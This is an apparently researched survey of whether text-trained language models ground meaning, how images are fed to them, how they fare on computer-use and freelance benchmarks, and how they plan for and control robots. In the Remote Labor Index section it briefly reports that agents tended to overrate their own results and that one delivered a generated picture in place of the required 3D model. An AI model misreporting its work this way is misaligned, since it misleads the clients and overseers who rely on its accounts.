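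Others accept that words need a link to the world but deny that each speaker has to make that link personally. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, gives the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Almost none of her readers have met Jean, but they can refer to her because they learned the name from someone who knew her. Most people know about distant galaxies and dead mathematicians in the same way. A model trained on text by people who have seen the world could also refer to things this way. Pavlick also separates two requirements that critics often combine: that a speaker intend to communicate and that words connect to perception. If symbols get their meaning mainly from their use in thought, as many linguists think, a model's lack of communicative intent would be only weak evidence that its words lack meaning.

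Chalmers (2024) gives the most general reply in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*. He reduces the critics' argument to two premises, that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires senses, and attacks the second. He describes a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images. It seems conceivable that such a being could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers takes this as good evidence that a pure thinker is possible, unless some hidden fact about thinking rules it out. He examines several candidates for such a fact, including the theory that sensory experience partly makes up all concepts, which he finds plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

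Chalmers then gives the pure thinker the ability to read and write. It can now learn from testimony that Barack Obama was president, and it can refer to Obama because other people's use of the name connects it to the man. But Chalmers thinks it still could not fully grasp concepts such as "red", "loud" or "painful", concepts of bodily movement such as dancing, and arguably some concepts of space. It would know how these concepts are structured, for example that orange lies between red and yellow, without having the experiences.

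Chalmers is replying to a claim of impossibility, and he does not conclude that language models think. Even if a pure thinker is possible, predicting the next token may not create one. But he and the critics largely agree that a text-only system should be weakest in sensation, movement and perhaps space. Researchers can test that prediction without settling the definition of meaning.

### Colours, directions and places inside text-only models

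A model represents each word or phrase as a vector. The closer two vectors are, the more similarly the model treats the words or phrases they represent. People see red as closer to orange than to blue. If the model's vectors for the three words show the same pattern, the model has captured some of the structure of colour without seeing any. Researchers can compare the model's distances with how similar people find the colours, for every pair of colour words.

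Abdou and colleagues did so with CIELAB, a coordinate system for colours based on how similar they look to people. According to Pavlick, they found the two sets of distances broadly similar, though the match was worse for words with more than one sense, such as "orange" and "violet". Pavlick does not see this as a failure, because a good representation of "orange" ought to reflect the fruit as well as the colour.

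Patel and Pavlick asked whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary language. A lost hiker who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. Similarly, a model that already has the right relations between directions or colours should need only a few examples to place the rest. They showed models some words paired with the directions or colours they stand for, then tested the models on other words. In one test, the examples were the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could find the right word for distant colours such as navy. They did significantly better than chance, though Pavlick describes the results as far from perfect.

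Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models represent where places are. They fed the models place names, recorded the internal activity and fitted a linear formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude from it. The formula also worked for places they had left out of the fitting. A linear formula is too simple to contain geographical knowledge of its own, so the models must have organised the places roughly as they lie on a map. The result is impressive but perhaps not very surprising, because a great deal of text mentions which places are near each other.

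In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether each item had the same close neighbours in both. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model are converging because the same world produced both the images and the text. However, the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours, and they leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or something important. Text-only models can also caption images after researchers add just a linear conversion from an image program's output, though the captions are sometimes coarse, for example calling a tennis racket a baseball bat.

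One objection is that a model can contain information without using it. Pavlick reviews experiments that test this by changing models' internal states. In one, researchers edited a model's stored fact about the physicist Pierre Curie so that his field became medicine, and its predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. She warns that the methods are new and that each study needs scrutiny, but different methods lead to similar conclusions. The Curie example concerns a written fact and does not show that models use their knowledge of colour or space in the same way.

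Together, the experiments are good evidence that text-only models know more than which words occur together. The models have learned how colours, directions and places relate, and this knowledge is organised well enough to extend to new cases. However, none of the experiments required a model to find an object in front of it or to adjust a movement as the object slipped.

They also can't show how much better a model with senses would have done. Measuring that would take two models trained on identical text, one with grounding and one without. Pavlick and colleagues tried this using cooking videos and found no measurable difference. Pavlick doesn't treat the result as support for her view, because the language was so restricted and her team might have combined video and text badly.

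### Weaker results on the senses and movement

The most direct test of where text falls short is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compared how models and people rated about 4,442 words on various scales. Some of the human ratings came from the Glasgow Norms, which collected ratings from 829 people. Some scales had no direct link to the body, such as how pleasant or how arousing a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience something through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or internal bodily sensation, or through actions of the hands, legs, mouth, head or torso.

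The models agreed with people most on the scales without a bodily link, less on those for the senses and least on those for movement, according to *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study. The critics and Chalmers would have predicted this order. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, did better than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM on scales related to vision.

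GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, which makes the comparison between them weaker evidence. The largest gains were also on concreteness and on how easily a word calls up an image, both of which the study groups with the non-sensory scales. The ordering of the three groups of scales is better evidence because it does not depend on comparing models from different generations.

Low agreement may also have causes other than missing knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' performance by fine-tuning them on a portion of the human sensorimotor ratings. The models may already have had most of the information and needed to learn how people use the scales. Or the ratings may have taught them something new, in which case they still learned it from text, since the ratings are numbers attached to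 words. Either way, a model that correctly rates how much "kick" involves the legs has learned a fact about kicking, which does not give it the ability to kick.

To find out what kinds of text prepare a model to work with images, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on different mixtures of text, then gave them image inputs and tested them. Text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, contributed most to later reasoning about images, and the benefit kept growing as they added more of it. Descriptions of how things look were also essential, but the gains from them levelled off quickly. The ability to perceive what an image contains did not come from any single kind of text and depended more on the image encoder and the training on images. This suggests that a model can learn much of how to use visual information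 from text, but not the information itself.

### Predicting the results of actions in text

Knowing that a glass is fragile is of little use to an agent that cannot predict what will happen if it drops one. A text world model makes such predictions by taking a description of a situation and a proposed action, then writing a description of what follows. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which covers websites, computer code, conversations and simulated households. It reports that single-step predictions are about 99% accurate in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

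Errors can still build up over a long plan, as in the twenty-step job described earlier. Even at 99% accuracy per step, a model that never corrected its mistakes would get a 100-step plan entirely right only about 37% of the time. The researchers had also recorded between 40,000 and 70,000 sequences of actions and results in each environment and trained the models on them. The models' accuracy therefore shows that a language model can learn how an environment behaves from written records of it, but gives little indication of how much they had already learned from ordinary text.

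In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents in simulated rooms where every object's weight, temperature and position was available as text. An agent asked to clear a workbench might find a mug it can lift, a 50 kg spool of cable that needs two agents and a coffee stain that needs a cloth, none of which the instruction mentions. Apart from a few small models, the agents succeeded on 85 to 96% of tasks that spelled out the action. Wang and colleagues report only 29 to 53% success when the task depended on conditions in the environment that the instruction left out.

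The detailed scores are less bleak than this contrast suggests. The low range matches the hardest category, in which agents had to find tools, judge their own limits and cooperate, for example to repair a television. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53% in that category but 91% when it only had to notice that an object was too heavy to move alone. It scored 56% when it had to compare objects, for instance to find the heaviest cup, while the much older GPT-4o scored 78%. Giving agents a complete description of the environment raised their success with tools by up to 28 points but lowered their success at recognising when they needed a partner by up to 23.

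Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents everything in words, so these failures are not due to missing senses. A robot in a real workshop would face the same decisions, but would first have to find the spool with a camera and try lifting it to learn its weight.

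## 2021 to 2026: language models learn to take in images and use computer screens

A photograph is a grid of coloured dots, while a language model works on vectors that stand for tokens. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found that they could connect images to existing language models with fairly little extra training. Getting models to notice fine detail and to use a mouse reliably took longer.

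### How an image becomes input to a language model

A language model converts each token of text into a vector of several thousand numbers before doing anything else with it. If another program turns an image into vectors of the same length, the model can process them in the same way. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Software cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. Each patch consists of 588 numbers, because every pixel has one value each for red, green and blue.
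2. An image encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the patches into 256 vectors. It takes the whole image into account, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can reflect whether the fur belongs to a dog or a coat.
3. A projection converts these vectors into ones that the language model can use. In the simplest version it is a single matrix *W*, and each new vector is *W* times the old one. If the encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers and the language model's have 4,096, *W* contains about 4.2 million numbers, all learned from examples.
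4. The language model receives the converted vectors together with the vectors for the user's question, and writes its answer one token at a time.

The language model needs surprisingly little change. In 2021, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind built a system called Frozen, named for its language model, whose seven billion parameters they kept fixed. They trained only an image encoder, adjusting it so that its output led the language model to write the right caption. Frozen could then answer simple questions about pictures, though much less accurately than specialised systems. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) applied the idea to the much larger Chinchilla. Its developers added new layers between Chinchilla's fixed ones so that the model could use the image vectors when processing text. With 32 examples of each task, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 tests of image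 and video understanding.

LLaVA (2023) used the single matrix described in step 3. Its developers, Liu, Li and colleagues, also needed example conversations about images. These were scarce, so they had GPT-4 write roughly 158,000 without access to the images, using captions and lists of the objects and their positions.

All three systems started from a model already trained on a large amount of text. A model can learn much of how to reason about images from text alone, so the developers mainly had to add perception, which saved a lot of training.

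### Training on text and images from the start

Developers can also train a model on text and images together from the beginning, as Google said it did with Gemini. Such a model may still have a separate image encoder. This design is called late fusion because the image joins the text only after the encoder has processed it. In early fusion, a single network processes both from the start, without a separate image encoder.

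In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to compare how early and late fusion scale. They found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Early fusion did better at smaller model sizes, took less compute to train and was easier to deploy. It improved significantly with a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parameters. These models learned separate parameters for text and images, which partly restored the separation between text and image processing that early fusion had removed.

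The study mainly addresses whether a model needs a separate encoder. It doesn't settle whether companies should stop building on finished text models, and Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that connecting pretrained parts takes remarkably little extra data. Still, if the designs scale about equally well, developers seem to have started with text models more to save money than out of technical necessity.

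### The 2024 tests on simple shapes

By 2024, models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored high on many tests of image understanding. A model can do well on such tests partly by guessing from context, since a photo of a kitchen probably contains a sink. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested models on seven tasks using plain geometric drawings, which lack such clues. The tasks included counting how often two lines cross, naming the letter inside a red circle and following one coloured line across a subway map (*Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration*, 2026). People find these tasks easy, but the four leading models averaged 58.07%.

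Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that the image encoders' output contained enough information to solve the tasks, even though training may have rewarded the encoders for capturing the gist of a picture. They tested this with linear probes, the same kind of simple formula that Gurnee and Tegmark used to read latitudes out of Llama 2. The language models were therefore failing to use information they had received. Accuracy also rose to nearly 100% when the shapes and letters were much further apart. The models could recognise a circle or a letter but could not locate it precisely relative to its neighbours.

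Clicking on a small icon and reading sheet music both require this kind of precision, and scores on both have risen sharply. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate the right item in a screenshot of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the error rate fell by about two thirds in one release. In a test of transcribing printed string quartets, where 1 is a perfect copy, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84. A page of a quartet contains hundreds of small notes whose pitch depends on their exact height on five closely spaced lines, so a model with the weaknesses of 2024 models could hardly have done well on it.

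Models still struggled in mid-2026 with documents that have fine print and require difficult reasoning. Agentpedia lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a test on dense professional documents, and at 57.9% on questions about scanned US Treasury bulletins. Both tests require perception and reasoning, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty is visual.

### How far screen use lagged behind software in 2025

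METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the use of websites and desktop programs with software and reasoning tasks by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to fit METR's usual curve. In those cases, the researchers assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in METR's software suite, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-minute horizon would complete 50% of two-minute tasks, 35% of four-minute tasks and 23% of eight-minute tasks. The researchers then searched for the horizon that best reproduced the published score.

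| Kind of task | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

Screen use was far behind but improving at about the same rate. METR puts the lag at about two years. This is consistent with the figures, since a horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, and at four months per doubling it takes 23 months to make up that difference.

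Weak vision explains only part of this lag. OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday desktop computer tasks using screenshots, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But WebArena lets agents read a web page's underlying structure as text, and horizons there were about as short. Agents probably also struggled to find their way around unfamiliar programs, whatever form the input took.

The comparison with driving is weaker evidence about language models, because Tesla's software is not a language model. At 20 months per doubling, a 50-fold improvement in driving would take more than nine years. But METR measured driving by how long the system runs between failures in real traffic, while all the other figures come from benchmarks, which are generally easier to improve on than real work. METR also considers the OSWorld estimate highly uncertain, because it had only an overall score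 and no second benchmark of the same kind to check it against.

The researchers could not calculate a meaningful horizon for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video, so length is a poor measure of difficulty.

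### Computer use and 3D modelling in 2026

People complete about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, and by mid-2026 the best models scored higher. Agentpedia gives Fable 5 a score of 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. OSWorld 2.0, the successor, has much longer tasks and gives partial credit. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. The gain in speed matters as much as the gain in accuracy, because an agent that has to stop for a new screenshot after each click can easily be slower than the person it is meant to help.

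On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%, but Anthropic had modified the test in three ways, so its score is only roughly comparable with the other two.

Models that output only text can do this work because many drawings and 3D objects can be stored as text. A vector drawing is a file that lists shapes, coordinates and colours. In OpenSCAD, a free design program, the user describes an object in a script. A cup, for example, can be a cylinder with a narrower cylinder subtracted from it. A model writes the file or script, then uses a picture of the result to correct its mistakes. This works well for objects made of regular parts but much less well for a face or a crumpled cloth, which fits Browning and LeCun's point about irregular shapes.

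### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

Scores now depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only its own written notes from one turn to the next. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

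| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The adapted score for Opus 5 comes from a different harness, made by Strands Agents, a developer of open-source agent software.

The scores differ between the columns mostly because the adapted harness lets the model keep its reasoning. At its "low" effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapted one, so keeping its reasoning helped far more than thinking longer. ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing companies and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The adapted score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a customer could get the model to do.

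GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed for each level. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games.

The results are limited evidence about vision, because the games have fixed rules and a limited format, so a symbolic description can capture everything that matters in them. Astra turned each scene into shorthand, with notes such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. When ARC Prize let it run code in a third harness, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, then added one program for combat and another to predict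 the patrols. Strands Agents completed every level with Opus 5 without using screenshots. Models seem to be extremely good at learning about a new environment once they have such a description, but ARC Prize itself points out that these games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### What models lose if they accept only text

Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first among models, and its *Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* of the model lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output. Some well-known open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do not accept images, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both from 2025.

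Being unable to see images is a small handicap for much of the work that models do. Code and command lines are already text, web pages have a text version underneath, and the Strands result suggests that the same is true of some puzzles that people solve by looking. The handicap is greater when nobody has described the scene in words. Another program can give a text-only model a caption, but the caption may leave out a detail the task depends on. The model also cannot look at a drawing or web page it has just produced, so it may not notice that two labels overlap. It needs that visual check when a client will judge the work by its appearance, though not when it only has to fix a program's logic.

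### Freelance work with images, sound and 3D models

The Remote Labor Index tests models on work of that kind. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, that its developers collected from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder. The projects cover fields including architecture, animation, audio, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's work for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

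The best rate was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. Fable 5 reached about 16% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports figures that Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best rate therefore doubled about four times in thirteen months. It can't double twice more without exceeding 100%, and the last projects may well be much harder than the first.

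The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes some of the July results. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked carelessly made. Another client supplied a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements and asked for a new plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

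The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to reduce the need for human evaluators, but the judge overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. To catch a fake like the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the object from several sides. The Center says agents are still weakest at this kind of computer use, which is consistent with the lag METR found a year earlier.

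The July gains came from changes to the test setup as well as better models. The testers gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that checked the work against the brief and sent it back for revision, because agents tended to overrate their own results. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models, although its higher prices account for at least some of the difference.

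Models' success rates did not fall as the time a professional needed for a project went up. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music from a recording or test a fast-moving game, both of which a professional can do fairly quickly. The time horizon therefore cannot summarise progress on this kind of work, even if it describes progress in software well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR similarly expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

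Matching a freelancer on a self-contained brief is also easier than doing a job inside an organisation. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and graders held the work to the standards they would apply to a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

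## 2022 to 2025: language models plan for robots and are retrained to move them

To clean up a spilled drink, a robot needs to know that a sponge would help, find one, and pick it up. By 2022 language models had the general knowledge but could not see the room or move an arm. Researchers first used them to choose among movements that a robot had already learned. From 2023 they also retrained such models to produce the movements.

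### Choosing a step that is both useful and feasible

A language model asked to help with a spill may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none. SayCan, a system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built at Google, avoided this by restricting the model to a list of short skills, such as "find a sponge". It chose each step as follows:

1. The language model, PaLM, scored how useful each skill would be. The score was the probability that PaLM gave to the skill's description as the next line of a written plan.
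2. A second model used the robot's camera image to estimate the chance that the robot would succeed at each skill in its current position.
3. The system multiplied the two numbers, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest product.
4. The system added that skill to the plan and repeated the process until "done" came out on top.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how this works for the spill when no sponge is in view.

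| Possible step | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The language model alone would have had the robot pick up a sponge it could not see. SayCan multiplies the model's score for each action by the robot's estimated chance of completing it, which favours looking for a sponge first. In a real kitchen, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the person, who still had to do the wiping.

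Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, the system planned correctly 84% of the time and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so the change of room worsened the robot's execution much more than its planning. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, all 21 plans were correct but the robot completed only a third of them.

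Without the feasibility scores, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. It fell most, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room. With the same physical skills, the robot completed 74% of the instructions when it used PaLM and 61% when it used FLAN. Better language models could therefore improve robots directly, at least where poor planning limited them.

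### Writing programs for the robot

SayCan could choose only from skills that someone had already trained. To move a can slightly to the right, it would have needed a skill for doing exactly that. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write a short Python program instead. They supplied functions for detecting objects and moving the robot, along with a few examples of instructions and matching programs. In simplified form, a program for moving the can might look like this:

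```
grasp("can")
x, y = gripper_position()
move_gripper(x, y + 0.1)
release()
```

The model translated "slightly" as 0.1 metres. A program can also contain a loop that keeps the robot driving until its camera detects an apple.

In a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls, Liang and colleagues compared this method with CLIPort, a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On the kinds of spatial task CLIPort had trained on, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the written programs. On new kinds of task, CLIPort almost always failed, while the written programs succeeded on 62% of spatial tasks and 80% of tasks with many steps. Liang and colleagues also ran the method on real robots but did not measure success rates there.

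Such a program can do only what its available functions allow. None of the perception tools of 2022 could detect whether a path was bumpy, and a robot without a function for folding cloth could not fold any. Later systems monitor their running programs and revise them, according to the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). Another survey, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), still describes physical grounding as the central bottleneck, because code is made of discrete symbols while a moving arm is affected by contact, imperfect calibration and chance.

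### Movements as tokens

The language models in SayCan and Code as Policies received no camera images. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave PaLM these images, converted into vectors as described in the previous section. PaLM-E could then use new images after each step to change its plan if something had gone wrong. It still wrote its plans in words, and a separate model called RT-1 turned each written step into arm movements.

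PaLM-E also showed that a robot planner can benefit from training data unrelated to robots. In a simulated stacking test with only 320 examples of each planning task, a version trained only on that robot's data succeeded about 32% of the time, while a version trained on a broad mixture, less than 9% of it from robots, succeeded 74% of the time.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced four months later, produced the movements itself. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) represented each small movement as eight whole numbers. One determines whether the robot stops, three shift the gripper, three rotate it and one sets how far it opens. The researchers divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 bins, so if a gripper could move up to 10 cm in either direction per step, each bin would cover about 0.8 mm.

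RT-2 received a camera image and an instruction and responded with a string of tokens, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255", in the same way it answered questions about pictures. Software converted the tokens into a movement, the robot carried it out, and the model received a new image. RT-2 was an early vision-language-action model, which is a language and image model trained further to output robot movements.

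While training the model on robot data, Brohan and colleagues also kept training it on web images and text so that it would retain what it had learned from them. On tasks from the robot data, RT-2 did no better than RT-1, and both succeeded a little over 90% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. On instructions involving ideas absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, the better version of RT-2 scored 60% and RT-1 scored 17%.

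RT-2 was also much larger than RT-1, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of web data. A better test compared two five-billion-parameter versions of RT-2 trained on the same robot data. The version that started from a pretrained language and image model averaged a 42% success rate in unfamiliar conditions, while the one trained from scratch averaged 9%.

Web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements. RT-2 could not fold a towel, wipe with one or reliably grasp an object by its handle, since the robot data included no such actions. In a table-top test, a smaller version pushed a pen correctly at first but could not stop it from rolling off the table. The critics of text-only models had roughly predicted that concepts would carry over from text and pictures but skilled movement would not.

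### A separate part for smooth motion

The largest RT-2 model could issue only one to three commands per second, which is too slow for delicate work. *π0* (2024), from the start-up Physical Intelligence, added a smaller network called an action expert to a language and image model. The action expert uses the larger model's internal activity to output movements as continuous quantities instead of tokens.

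The action expert uses a method called flow matching. It starts with a sequence of random commands and adjusts the whole sequence in a few rounds until it forms a plausible movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the April 2026 version, which produces 50 commands in five rounds. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands per second and use the first 15 or 25 in each sequence before replacing the rest with a new one. The model therefore needs to produce a sequence only two or three times per second, about as often as the largest RT-2 produced a single command.

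π0.7 has an action expert with 860 million parameters on top of a model with four billion. Tokens still have a role in training, because the larger model learns to predict movements in tokenised form while the action expert learns the continuous version.

Ai and colleagues also gave the model labels for speed, quality and mistakes along with each instruction. Their training data included clumsy demonstrations and failures, and a model trained on all of it without labels tends to learn an average of good and bad technique. When they used the trained model, they set the labels to request fast, high-quality, error-free work. Adding lower-quality recordings of laundry folding improved the results when the data was labelled, but could make them worse when it wasn't.

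The most impressive test used a pair of large industrial arms called UR5e. The company had recorded these arms doing other tasks, but had recorded folding only on other robots, mostly smaller and lighter. π0.7 succeeded in folding T-shirts with the UR5e arms 80% of the time. Ten expert remote operators, also folding with these arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. They got slightly further through the task on average, and would presumably have improved with practice.

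The model also changed its technique. Operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. Adapting a delicate skill to a very different body is an advance over RT-2, which was limited to the movements in its robot data.

### Whether the air fryer task was new

Ai and colleagues also say π0.7 can combine known skills to do new tasks, and their main example is putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. The model failed when it got only the overall instruction, but succeeded when a person coached it through each step, for example by telling it to open the air fryer. The company then trained a planner on records of the coaching so that it could give these instructions, and the robot could then do the task about as well without a person.

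The dispute is over how new the task was. Physical Intelligence had collected no recordings of it, and found only two episodes in its own data in which a robot closed an air fryer, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. But the training data also included DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The Decoder notes that one DROID clip shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence replies that this is quite different from what its robot did.

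The clip seriously weakens the air fryer as an example of a new task, since replacing the bottle with a sweet potato gives nearly the same sequence of actions. The result still has some value, because the clip shows a different robot and the model had to adapt the movements. Ai and colleagues concede that with such a large dataset they can't say for certain which tasks are new. They add that the distinction matters little in practice if users get the behaviour they ask for.

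Whether a robot needs a similar example for each task matters for forecasts, because if it does, its abilities will grow only as fast as someone records examples. Ai and colleagues found some support for this concern. When they removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on unfamiliar short tasks fell substantially, and much further than when they removed a random 20%.

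### Why robot data is scarce

Companies can collect the text and pictures that people post for their own reasons, but hardly anyone records the joint angles and grip forces involved in washing up. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses how very little high-quality data there is from robots handling real objects. The recordings behind RT-2 took 13 robots 17 months in an office kitchen. Even if those robots had worked day and night, they would have produced only about 18 years of experience.

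*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of the shortage. The 100,000-year figure comes from converting the words and images used to train large models into time, according to the abstract of a talk at NYU by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Ambi Robotics. The scale is plausible, because someone reading nonstop at 240 words per minute would need about 8,000 years to read the 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022, and later models have trained on far more.

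This estimate compares amounts of data and is not a forecast of how long robots will take to catch up. A model learns different things from an hour of text than from an hour of handling objects, and a robot model built on a pretrained language and image model can already identify a sponge. Still, a gap this large is hard to close by recording alone. At 2,000 working hours a year, about 440,000 people would have to operate robots for a year to record 100,000 years of continuous activity.

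Remote operation gives the most useful data, because it captures the exact commands that produced each movement, but an hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time. The UR5e result suggests that companies could record skills on cheap robots that are easy to operate, then transfer those skills to industrial arms.

Video of people is far more plentiful, but it doesn't show how hard a hand grips or which commands would make a robot do the same. π0.7 uses video partly through a world model, a separate model that predicts how a scene will change. The world model generates an image of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, and the robot tries to reach that state. Physical Intelligence had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked a robot to do the reverse, these images were critical to its success.

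Robots can practise in simulation without breaking anything, and SayCan's feasibility model learned this way, but simulated objects don't slip, bend and roll exactly as real ones do. Robots can also learn from their own attempts. π0.7 trained on records of earlier models' attempts, including failures, and did worse on every task tested when the researchers left these records out.

Goldberg prefers to put robots into commercial use and collect data as they work. This requires robots that are useful from the start, so he would combine AI with conventional engineering. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on such engineering or on more data. It also reports that Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect the data-driven approach to produce humanoid robots that can perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. Goldberg, Musk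 and Huang all have a commercial interest in which approach succeeds.

### Butter-Bench: planning without the difficult movements

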